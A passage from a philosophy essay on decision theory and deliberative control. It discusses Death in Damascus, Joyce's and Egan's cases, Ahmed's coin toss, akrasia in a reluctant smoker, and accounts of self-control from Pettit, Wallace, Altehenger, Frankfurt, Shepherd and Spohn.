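The two cities are equally good at the resting point, but the cost of the journey to Aleppo still makes the man lean towards Damascus. The journey is worth its cost only if Death is somewhat more likely to be in Damascus than in Aleppo. Since the predictions are perfect, the man can believe this only if he also thinks he is more likely to be in Damascus himself.

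The instability disappears if the predictor is poor enough. If Death were right only 54% of the time, the man could settle on Damascus, because staying would be worth 0.46 × 10 = 4.6 and leaving 0.54 × 10 − 1 = 4.4.

### An assassin who can't make up her mind

At 0.55 the man has not chosen a city, and further calculation won't lead him to choose one. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that rational deliberation can end this way. For Arntzenius, rationality lies in the settled state of mind. He also thinks it counts against the rationality of going to a city if the man would regret going there as soon as he had decided to. Joyce thinks such regret doesn't count against an option when every option would bring it, so the man may pick either city.

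Joyce sums up his position as "Decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions!" In his view, CDT always specifies how an agent should evaluate her options, but she shouldn't act on that evaluation until she has considered all her available evidence about what her options would cause, including evidence from her own preferences. Before acting, she must also be able to believe that she will do what she ranks highest.

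He applies this to a case that Andy Egan presented as a counterexample to CDT. An assassin has a gun aimed at King Alfred. Killing him would begin a golden age, worth 10, but if she shoots and misses, he will have her tortured, which is worth −10. Refraining is worth 0. In her population, 30% have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, and they miss. Only 10% of the others shoot, and they never miss.

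At first, the assassin's credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Egan takes CDT to recommend shooting, and thinks this is clearly wrong because 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion. Joyce replies that the assassin shouldn't act yet. Her preference for shooting is evidence that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. Once she takes this into account, shooting looks worse. She stops revising her credence in the lesion when it reaches 0.5 and both options are worth 0.

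How strongly she is then leaning towards shooting depends on which of her other beliefs she holds fixed:

- She might hold fixed what her act would show about the lesion. Her credence that she has it is 0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she doesn't. Her credence that she will shoot then settles at 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5.
- She might hold fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot. Her credence that she will shoot then settles at 0.4, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

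Joyce connects the first approach with a libertarian view of free will, on which the lesion doesn't limit how likely she can become to shoot. The second suits a compatibilist, who sees her act as partly an effect of the lesion. Joyce prefers the second but admits he has no principled argument against the first. So the model leaves open whether to treat a choice as an intervention or as an effect of earlier causes, and the assassin has to take a side on that before she can work out whether to lean towards shooting.

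Joyce also gives an agent's act-credences a different meaning once she has settled. They are predictions while she is deliberating, but afterwards they measure how strongly her motives favour each option. She can believe that 40% of people with her motives would shoot without being 40% confident that she will shoot. If she then shoots, she will have picked one of two options that she thought equally good.

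Harper thought that an agent in this position would have "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". That leaves the agent with rather limited control over her action. Her beliefs and desires explain why she is torn between the two options, and how far she leans toward each, but not why she finally shoots. She could still have deliberative control if she would stop and reconsider on learning something new, such as that her hand was trembling. But if a random twitch determined which option she took, her deliberation would not have selected it.

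Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation is supposed to settle on an option. A man who is still undecided at midnight will be in one city or the other, and advice to be undecided doesn't help him choose between them. Schwarz's blog post *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* defends the idea that decision theory should primarily recommend states of decision or indecision. In almost every realistic case, the recommended state is to have decided on one act, so recommending the state amounts to recommending the act. The two recommendations differ only in cases like the assassin's.

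Others have looked for a rule that picks an act even here. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, proposes a theory that stays close to CDT but agrees with Egan about his examples. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett instead compare how badly each option fails to be ratifiable. If the journey has a disutility of 1, Damascus is worse than Aleppo by 9 once the man has decided on Damascus, and Aleppo is worse than Damascus by 11 once he has decided on Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus. For the assassin, the figures are 5 for shooting and 7.5 for refraining, so she should shoot, which Egan thought was clearly wrong.

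### Paying for a coin toss

In Dicing with Death, a version of the story that Ahmed published in 2014, a merchant offers to toss a coin to decide where the man goes. Death can predict whether the man will accept but not how the coin will land. Suppose the merchant's fee costs 1 and the journey is free again. Paying seems sensible, because it gives the man an even chance of surviving when he would otherwise almost certainly die. Under EDT, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 and each city is worth 0.

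CDT never recommends the toss. If d is the man's credence that Death is in Damascus, going to Aleppo is worth 10d and staying is worth 10(1 − d). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth 4. The same argument works for any fee, however small.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) accepts this calculation but denies that paying is the only rational option. In Skyrms's model, the man ends his deliberation with a credence of 0.5 in each city and 0 in paying. If he can then break the tie in a way that Death can't foresee, perhaps by tossing the penny he was going to pay the merchant, he gets the benefit of the merchant's coin without paying. Ahmed's example therefore works only if Death can foresee how the man will break the tie but not how the merchant's coin will land.

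Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe this. Death might use statistics about the man's past behaviour, but they would be a poor guide to what he does after meeting Death for the first time. If Death instead simulated the man's deliberation, the simulation would reach the same state of indecision and then stop, because whatever the man does next is random from his own point of view.

The argument about simulation has a gap. A computer can generate numbers that look random to someone reading them but are predictable to anyone who knows the program. Similarly, the tie may break because of a process in the man's brain that he can't observe but Death can.

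Lu also argues that people want to pay because they confuse the case with a different one. In that other case, a footballer takes a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The footballer has a gadget that makes the direction of his kick random but leaves a small scar on his hand. He should obviously use it, as CDT recommends, because it stops the goalkeeper from reading him. A second goalkeeper has the same record, but he predicts the direction as soon as the footballer steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would only scar the footballer here, and that Death resembles this second goalkeeper.

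Not everyone will share that intuition. Suppose half of the players who used the gadget against the second goalkeeper had scored, compared with 1% of the others. Anyone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem would presumably accept the scar. Lu admits that causal decision theorists will fare badly if Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin, while blaming this on the bizarre situation.

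Schwarz's post *Dicing with death* compares how the two theories would do on average, depending on what Death can foresee. With a fee of 1, the results are:

| What Death can foresee | Someone who follows CDT | Someone who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 4 |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only in the third row, which is Ahmed's case. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there after all. Being undecided between options is usually worth their average, which would be 5 here. But if Death can foresee how the tie will break, an undecided man is certain to die, so his indecision is worth 0. Going straight to either city looks better to him than remaining undecided, so he hasn't reached a resting point. The same is true of the original story if Death also predicts tie-breaks perfectly.

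In that case, CDT doesn't endorse any choice or any state of indecision. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the man had to give up his arms to toss the coin. EDT would still recommend tossing it if living without arms was better than dying. But if he was confident that he would toss the coin, he would think Death was equally likely to be in either city, so he would expect that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. Perhaps decision theory gives no answer here, or perhaps it needs a further rule for comparing states that aren't resting points. Schwarz notes that deciding to toss the coin would rank highest if we compared such states by their expected utility.

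In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares say they think Ahmed's example shows that CDT considers too few ways in which the world might depend on a choice. In their *functional decision theory*, the agent asks what would happen if his way of making decisions produced each possible answer. Death's prediction also depends on that answer, so if the man chooses a city himself, he will find Death there. He should therefore pay for the coin.

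### Decisions that defeat or support themselves

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) discuss theories with the decision dependence Fusco appealed to, meaning that what a person ought to do can depend on what she expects to do. Under CDT, the man's choice is self-frustrating, because the more he expects to go to a city, the less reason he has to go there.

A decision can also be self-reinforcing. Suppose Death always waits in the city that the man *won't* visit, and the journey to Aleppo again costs 1. If p is the man's probability of staying in Damascus, then Damascus is worth 10p and Aleppo is worth 10(1 − p) − 1. They tie at p = 0.45, but this tie is unstable because any small change in p grows. If he starts above 0.45, he becomes certain that he will stay and gets 10. If he starts at 0.4, Aleppo is worth 5 and Damascus 4, so he becomes certain that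 he will leave and gets only 9. Both decisions are ratifiable. EDT recommends staying wherever he starts.

This is a problem for the view that act-credences never justify a choice. Under CDT, "I will probably go to Aleppo, so I should" is good reasoning here, because his going is evidence that Death is in Damascus. He may start at 0.4 only because he has a habit of travelling. The habit gives him no reason to prefer Aleppo, yet it determines where he ought to go. Similarly, if a trusted friend predicts that he will stay, he ought to stay.

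Anna Kusser and Spohn showed that instability can come from desires as well as beliefs, when taking an option changes how much the agent wants its possible outcomes. A diner who always wants whatever she hasn't ordered would have this problem even if nobody were predicting her choice.

### Changing credences and weighing reasons

Philosophers who use Skyrms's model call this process deliberation, but the model leaves out how the features of the options lead an agent to a decision. Those features enter the model only through the utilities. One man might hate leaving Damascus because his mother is ill there, and another because he dislikes camels. If both assign the journey a disutility of 1, they go through the same series of credences and reach the same equilibrium. A spreadsheet could also produce this series, so producing it doesn't require responding to anything about either city.

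Weighing reasons can change a person's credences in the way the model describes. If Death is probably in Damascus, a man there has a good reason to leave, and being moved by that reason will make him more confident that he will leave. But a brain scan showing that he was about to leave could make him equally confident. The model represents the change in the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether he is deliberating in Philip Pettit's stricter sense.

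Joyce would not regard this as a defect. He writes that "talk of deliberation here is a crutch," because he thinks it matters only that the agent's beliefs and desires are in equilibrium when she acts. By that standard, a man who reached 0.55 by a lucky guess would be as ready to act as one who had worked through every step.

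## A driver on autopilot and a reluctant smoker: whether maximizing amounts to deliberative control

Philip Pettit would deny that the man who reached 0.55 by a lucky guess had deliberated. Decision theory specifies which option fits an agent's beliefs and desires but, as Pettit points out, not how she comes to take it. She may have weighed the options, or something in her brain may have produced the right movement without her considering anything. The theory fits her equally well either way, as long as she takes the highest-ranked option.

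Pettit explains the difference with a robot that conforms to *modus ponens*, the rule of logic that allows anyone who accepts p and "if p, then q" to infer q. Whenever the robot represents both premises, its circuits make it represent q as well. It conforms to the rule but doesn't apply it, because it never considers whether q follows. A person who believes that it is raining, and that rain means there will be no match, may conclude just as automatically that there will be no match. But she can also ask whether the conclusion is justified, see that her other two beliefs support it, and accept it for that reason.

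Similarly, an agent can conform to the rule of maximizing expected utility without weighing anything, like the machine that pressed two levers in turn.

But applying a rule can't mean checking every step. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that if someone had to accept modus ponens as an extra premise before using it, she would need another premise to connect that one to the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point she has to draw the inference. People who deliberate therefore rely on steps that merely conform to rules, as the robot does, but they can recheck a step that looks doubtful.

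### Deliberation on standby

People do most things without this kind of reflection. Pettit's example is a driver on autopilot, who completes a familiar journey while thinking about something else. She isn't deliberating about her driving, but if something went wrong, such as a lorry blocking the road, she would start paying attention and work out what to do. Pettit thinks this is enough for her deliberation to control her driving. Spohn similarly holds that most habits are under rational control.

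How much control the driver has depends on what would get her attention. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd measures a person's control over carrying out an intention by how often they would succeed across a large and suitable range of circumstances. Suppose a darts player aiming at the bullseye would hit it in 11 cases out of 100 and land within an inch of it in 46. His control is 0.11 if only hitting the bullseye counts as success, and 0.46 if landing within an inch is enough.

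Suppose the driver would correct herself in 95 out of 100 cases where something blocked the road, but in only 20 out of 100 where she had absent-mindedly taken a wrong turn. One Saturday she sets out for the shops and ends up outside her office. Every turn was safe, so nothing alerted her. She had a lot of standby control over how she drove but very little over where she went.

An aircraft's autopilot might score higher than the driver, so a high success rate isn't enough for *deliberative* control. The process that makes the correction also matters. The driver considers what is blocking the road and what she could do about it, while the autopilot only adjusts its course.

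It may still seem wrong to say that her deliberation controlled a turn it did nothing to produce. Greenspan discusses some cases from Harry Frankfurt in which someone decides to act for "reasons of his own", while other causes, unknown to him, would have led him to do the same thing anyway. If standing by amounts to control, those causes controlled what he did, even though they did nothing to produce it.

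Pettit could accept part of this. In his political philosophy, a master who never interferes with a slave still controls him, because the slave does as he likes only while the master allows it. In Frankfurt's cases, the backup causes ensure that the man acts, but his own reasons explain why he does. Similarly, the driver turned left at the church out of habit, but her driving stays within limits she would accept because she is ready to deliberate.

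A single decision table can't show whether a driver is ready to stop and think. Two drivers might take the same best-ranked route, one with this readiness and the other in a trance. A decision theorist could reply that other tables would show the difference, since only the first driver would change her route on learning that a bridge was closed. That test captures part of standby control, but a robot that recalculated its route would also pass it.

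### The beggar's need

Pettit also argues that it would be a mistake to deliberate by computing one's own utilities. A woman who gives money to a beggar normally responds to his need. Her desire to help is part of why his need moves her, but she isn't thinking about that desire. She would be computing utilities if she instead looked inward, found that her desire to help was stronger than her desire to keep her money, and concluded that giving had the higher utility.

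Suppose a pill could remove her desire to help. Taking it might do just as well as giving if she gives only to satisfy that desire, but it would be useless if she cares about the beggar, because he would still be hungry.

Decision theory doesn't have to recommend the pill, because she assigns a high utility to the beggar's having a meal, and he won't have one if she takes the pill and walks on. Her utilities represent how much she cares about outcomes, so it is a mistake to treat utility as another thing to care about.

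Pettit's point doesn't rule out all calculation, either. If she suspects that the man isn't poor, she can ask how likely he is to need the money and how much good it would do. She is then weighting outcomes by their probabilities, but she is still thinking about him. Her own desires are relevant to other choices, such as what to have for dinner. A smoker can also reasonably count her craving as a reason to smoke, since it is unpleasant and a cigarette would relieve it, though she may still conclude that it isn't a good enough reason.

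### The smoker's lapse

Suppose the smoker does conclude that it is better to stop, and an hour later, without having changed her mind, she lights a cigarette. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Philosophy Now's *Akrasia* uses a smoker to illustrate one of the kinds that Aristotle described, in which a person reasons well but fails to act on her conclusion.

Her state of mind might look like this:

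| | How good she judges it to be | How strongly she wants to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 3 | 8 |
| Not smoking | 7 | 5 |

If we read her utilities from her behaviour, smoking had the higher utility because she smoked. We then can't call her smoking a lapse, since she took her best-ranked option just as a contented smoker would. We also can't explain her smoking by its higher utility if our only evidence for that utility is that she smoked. Buchak describes the general objection that theories that define preferences by choices can't explain what causes those choices.

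Buchak also mentions a view on which a choice reveals a preference only if it agrees with what the person says she prefers. The smoker's words and behaviour disagree, so on this view she hasn't revealed a preference. This view doesn't hide her conflict, but it leaves decision theory with no ranking to apply.

If her utilities represent her judgement instead, not smoking gets 7 and smoking gets 3. We can then say that she acted irrationally, but we need something else to explain why she smoked, such as the strengths in the last column.

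Alternatively, her preferences may have changed for a while, like those of the woman in Bratman's example who wanted a second beer. Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) treats temptation as such a temporary shift. If the smoker's preferences shifted this way, she maximized her utility both when she resolved to stop and when she lit up, and the problem is whether to stick to plans. This probably fits many lapses, but not those of a smoker who still thinks, with the cigarette in her hand, that she would do better to put it out.

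Spohn suggests that decision theorists can allow for weakness of will by treating the act itself as uncertain. For example, one of the reluctant smoker's options might be deciding not to smoke, which would give her a 0.4 chance of not smoking. This would help her plan around her weakness, as Professor Procrastinate did when he declined the review, but it doesn't explain the weakness.

### Wallace's bystander

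The last column of the smoker's table fits a popular theory of action, according to which people always act on their strongest desire, meaning the one with the most power to move them. Altehenger, in *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*, lists Davidson, Pettit and Michael Smith among its supporters.

The philosopher Jay Wallace objected in 1999 that this theory leaves no room for real deliberative agency. On this theory, the smoker can deliberate about what is best, but she will act on her judgement only if her strongest desire happens to match it. Desires are states that people find themselves in, and a craving may persist whatever she concludes. Wallace thinks that if she does what she judged best, it is a "fortuitous coincidence". His *Three Conceptions of Rational Agency* (1999) makes a related point, that desires which are merely given can't fully explain how people's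 views about their reasons guide them.

The obvious reply is that she can control herself by taking a cold shower, or picturing the tar in her lungs, until her craving weakens. Wallace answers that if we can control ourselves only by manipulating our desires and hoping for the right result, we are "passive bystanders at the scene of our own actions". Altehenger finds this unconvincing as it stands, because people seem to be active when they start such an effort.

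Wallace then poses a dilemma about how the effort starts. If the thought of tar just occurs to the smoker, she hasn't done anything. If she calls it to mind intentionally, according to the theory some further desire caused her to do so, and she was passive towards that desire too.

Altehenger answers with Chandra Sripada's account of self-control, on which the mind has two systems of motivation. Only *deliberative* desires can start an effort at self-control. *Impulsive* desires, such as the craving, can't help start one or keep it from starting. Altehenger agrees with Wallace that impulsive desires can reduce people to bystanders. But the function of deliberative desires is to help people act on their judgements, so an effort they cause is something the agent does.

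On this account, the smoker can resist in two ways. By thinking about tar, she might reduce the strength of her craving from 8 to 4, so that her desire not to smoke, at 5, becomes the strongest. Or she might block the craving, so that it keeps its strength of 8 but doesn't lead her to act. The second way seems to contradict the theory that people act on their strongest desire. Altehenger replies that the smoker's desires still determine what she does. She acts on her strongest deliberative desire if she succeeds in exercising self-control, and on the strongest of all her desires otherwise.

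Altehenger extends the account to the deliberation that comes before a judgement. To deliberate, people have to bring ideas to mind and keep their attention on them. A dieter looking at a doughnut may dwell on how good it would taste and end up judging that he has most reason to eat it. On the extended account, deliberative desires also motivate his efforts to think about the reasons against eating it.

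The smoker faces a similar danger. If her craving leads her to believe that one more cigarette won't matter, she will judge smoking to be best, and by smoking she will maximize the utility that represents her judgement. But she will have lost deliberative control, because the craving has distorted her reasoning. So even maximizing the utility that represents one's own judgements isn't enough for deliberative control.

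### Whether the problem has only moved back a step

Altehenger has a good answer to Wallace's complaint about coincidence. If the smoker resists because of desires whose function is to carry out her judgements, it is no accident that she does what she judged best.

It is less clear how much control this account gives the smoker on the nights when she fails. Either her deliberative desires were too weak to start an effort, or she made an effort and it failed. Sripada thinks success depends partly on the causal power of the mechanisms that carry out self-control, and the smoker didn't choose how strong these mechanisms or her desires would be. Altehenger suggests that deliberative desires agree with a person's judgements only when the system is working normally, which isn't up to the smoker either. Wallace could therefore say that she is still a bystander, this time to her own deliberative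 system.

In this sense the problem does move back a step, but it would on any account of self-control. Some process has to work without her controlling it, because if she had to control every process by which she controlled herself, she would need endlessly many processes, just as Carroll's reasoner would need endlessly many premises.

Wallace's own proposal doesn't solve the problem. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) rejects the belief-desire model and proposes that rational agents have a distinctive capacity for self-determining choice. Desires don't constrain this capacity, so the smoker could use it to put out the cigarette however strong her craving. But she could also use it to go on smoking, and we would still have to explain why she chose to act against her judgement. Kokko raised a similar difficulty for List's view that the smoker's psychology leaves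 both options open.

People who use self-control *against* their judgement are a more serious problem for Altehenger. Alfred Mele gives the example of Bruce, who judges it better not to break into a house with his friends but gives in to their pressure. During the break-in he is scared and has to control himself to go through with it. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, adds an injured athlete who has decided it would be best to retire but still forces herself through painful training.

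Altehenger could perhaps treat such cases as malfunctions of the deliberative system, but Koi argues that they are not rare. Koi defines self-control as what people use to stick to an *intention* when tempted to do otherwise, whether or not they think the intended act is best. People can also use it when they haven't ranked their options at all. If Koi is right, the athlete has plenty of self-control but isn't doing what her deliberation recommended. Self-control then differs from deliberative control, and someone can have it without maximizing anything.

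### Whose desires they are

Frankfurt explained a person's control over herself in terms of her desires about her own desires. He imagined an unwilling addict who wants a drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this last desire a *second-order volition*. He defined a *wanton* as someone who has no second-order volitions and, in words that *Frankfurt's Theory* quotes, "does not care about his will". A wanton may still be good at working out how to get what he wants. He could therefore maximize expected utility perfectly without having any of the control that the unwilling addict wants but lacks.

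Jeffrey proposed in 1974 that decision theory could represent attitudes like the reluctant smoker's as preferences among preferences. She might prefer smoking to not smoking, but prefer to have the opposite preference. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that these second-order preferences matter only when an act would help change or maintain ordinary ones. The smoker's could give her a reason to use nicotine patches to reduce her craving, but would give her a reason to put out tonight's cigarette only if doing so helped break the habit.

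Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that people can feel as alienated from a second-order desire as from any other. The smoker's wish to be free of her craving might come from an overbearing parent whose values she rejects. If we appeal to a third-order desire, the same question arises about that. Scanlon suggests that a desire may instead belong to someone because of its role in her life, even if she doesn't control it. The smoker's wish to be healthy could then be more truly hers than her craving, but this wouldn't explain how she could make that wish prevail.

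*Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Speaks 2004) explains that Velleman thinks Davidson's standard account of action leaves the agent out. In one of Velleman's cases, a man's unconscious desire to end a friendship causes him to offend his friend, but he doesn't do so intentionally. Velleman's answer is to find a mental state that plays the role of the agent.

Velleman argues that the state that plays the agent's role must be one she can't step back from and assess, because she would have to rely on it to do so. He proposes that this state is the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which can support whichever of her other motives has the better reasons behind it. For example, if the smoker's craving has a strength of 8 and the motivation to refrain has a strength of 5, this desire could add a strength of 4 to the motivation to refrain, bringing it to 9, enough to overcome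 the craving.

Speaks objects that Velleman seems to switch between two desires. The first is the desire to act for *some* reason, which nobody could lose and still be an agent. But this desire doesn't help the smoker choose between smoking and refraining, because she has a reason for each. The second is the desire to act for the *best* reasons. It would favour refraining, but she could lose it and still be an agent.

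In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby rejects the search for an agent among the workings of the mind. She thinks this search comes from a mistaken view of how to explain action, and that we should instead recognize the agent's place in the world.

### Controlling the decision itself

Even the desire to act for the best reasons gives no guidance to someone who hasn't yet worked out what those reasons are. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, raises this as part of a more general problem about how people control their decisions. When the basketball player Magic Johnson intended to make a hook shot, he had a definite idea of what to do, and his intention could guide his movements. But someone making up her mind intends only to decide what to do, which doesn't settle what she should decide.

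She can't just look up her preferences and choose the option at the top, because deliberating may change them. In one of Shepherd's examples, Dave is choosing between whole milk, which he enjoys, and skim milk, which would help him lose weight. If he remembers that he promised his wife not to buy whole milk, he has another reason to choose skim. Until he remembers, his ranking leaves out something he cares about. So he needs a way to judge when he has thought enough, as well as a ranking.

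Some philosophers conclude that a decision isn't something people do. Galen Strawson calls it a "rational reflex" that follows from deliberation, at least in most cases. Shepherd instead regards deliberation as a skill and deciding as part of it. A dancer doesn't plan each swivel of her hips, but she swivels them intentionally, because she is attending to the music and using practised movements to carry out her intention to dance. Similarly, people deliberate using practised mental operations such as imagining, comparing and forming an intention. They form an intention when they are attending to a plan, or to a reason for it, and recognize that it is time to adopt that plan.

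This explains how someone can control a decision that she couldn't have specified in advance, but the decision doesn't have to agree with her judgement. Shepherd argues that if people can make weak-willed decisions, they control those decisions too. The smoker may therefore control her decision to light up, even though she concluded after deliberating that she shouldn't.

Shepherd also accepts that acquiring an intention without even brief deliberation is not an intentional action. The driver probably acquires her intention to turn left this way. She can still turn intentionally, but it would be misleading to say that she decided to.

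### Choosing what to want

The smoker may have more control over her future preferences than over tonight's craving. In sophisticated choice, she predicts her future preferences but ranks her plans by her present ones. In Spohn's reflexive choice, she can also evaluate her future preferences and try to change them.

Suppose the smoker now assigns a utility of 6 to a life with cigarettes and 5 to a life without them. She expects that after a year of not smoking she would assign them 2 and 9. She should carry on smoking according to her present preferences. But she may think the later preferences are better to have, perhaps because she would see more clearly what smoking does to her. Reflexive choice takes this judgment into account and can recommend that she stop. If she regarded the change as a loss, she would have reason to resist it. Spohn mentions someone who hates the preferences he expects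 to have when he is senile and tries to suppress them. Spohn adds that people should also take account of expected changes in their beliefs, such as those caused by forgetting.

Spohn regards this as a formal version of the kind of autonomy Frankfurt and others have described. It doesn't apply to a wanton with fixed desires, because it assumes that people can influence what they will want. The smoker gains a kind of control that ordinary maximizing leaves out, since she no longer has to take her preferences as given.

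But reflexive choice is still a method of ranking options. Even if it ranks quitting highest, the smoker may fail to quit, just as she failed to act on her earlier judgement. Spohn also says he doesn't know whether her evaluation of her future preferences can be rational or irrational. If it can't be either, she could rationally cultivate her addiction because she admired the preferences it would give her.

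### Whether decision theory describes, distorts or allows for control

Spohn comes closest to claiming that decision theory *describes* deliberative control. He holds that, ideally, practical deliberation causes the act. Since people don't deliberate all the time, he prefers to say that the beliefs and desires represented in the decision model cause it. This may be true of an ideal agent. But a wanton's beliefs and desires can also cause him to take his best-ranked option, and so can the smoker's after her craving has distorted her judgement. A model that includes only the ranking and the act can't distinguish these people from someone whose deliberation is in control.

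Others think decision theory *distorts* rational agency. Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Rational Powers in Action II* that it has no satisfactory way of getting from a rational choice to a rational action. Suppose Mary prefers an apple to a pear. If she gets the apple by climbing an electric fence, which predictably destroys her sense of taste, she has chosen the fruit she prefers but hasn't acted rationally. A decision theorist can answer that climbing the fence should have been a separate option in the decision table, with the loss of taste as part of its outcome. This deals with the fence, but Mary will also have to adjust what she does as she goes. The theorist must then rank her options again at each step, and the rankings still won't show how she keeps track of what she is doing.

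Pettit's example of the beggar makes a stronger case for distortion, but only against those who treat decision theory as a guide to what people should think about when they deliberate. Someone who attended only to the strength of her own desires would overlook the beggar's need. The objection doesn't apply to Savage, who used the theory to check his decisions for consistency, because he could think about the beggar first and check the ranking afterwards.

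Pettit's argument therefore supports the more modest claim that decision theory is compatible with deliberative control. A woman can give the beggar money because he needs it and, in doing so, take the option with the highest expected utility. That option's place in the expected-utility ranking shows that her choice also fits everything else she believes and wants.

This verdict seems the most plausible, because someone can also have deliberative control without maximizing. Suppose the driver finds the bridge closed, thinks carefully about two other routes, and takes the slower one because she adds up the distances wrongly. She hasn't taken the option that ranks highest given her beliefs and desires, but her deliberation still governs where she goes, and she would turn round if she noticed the mistake.
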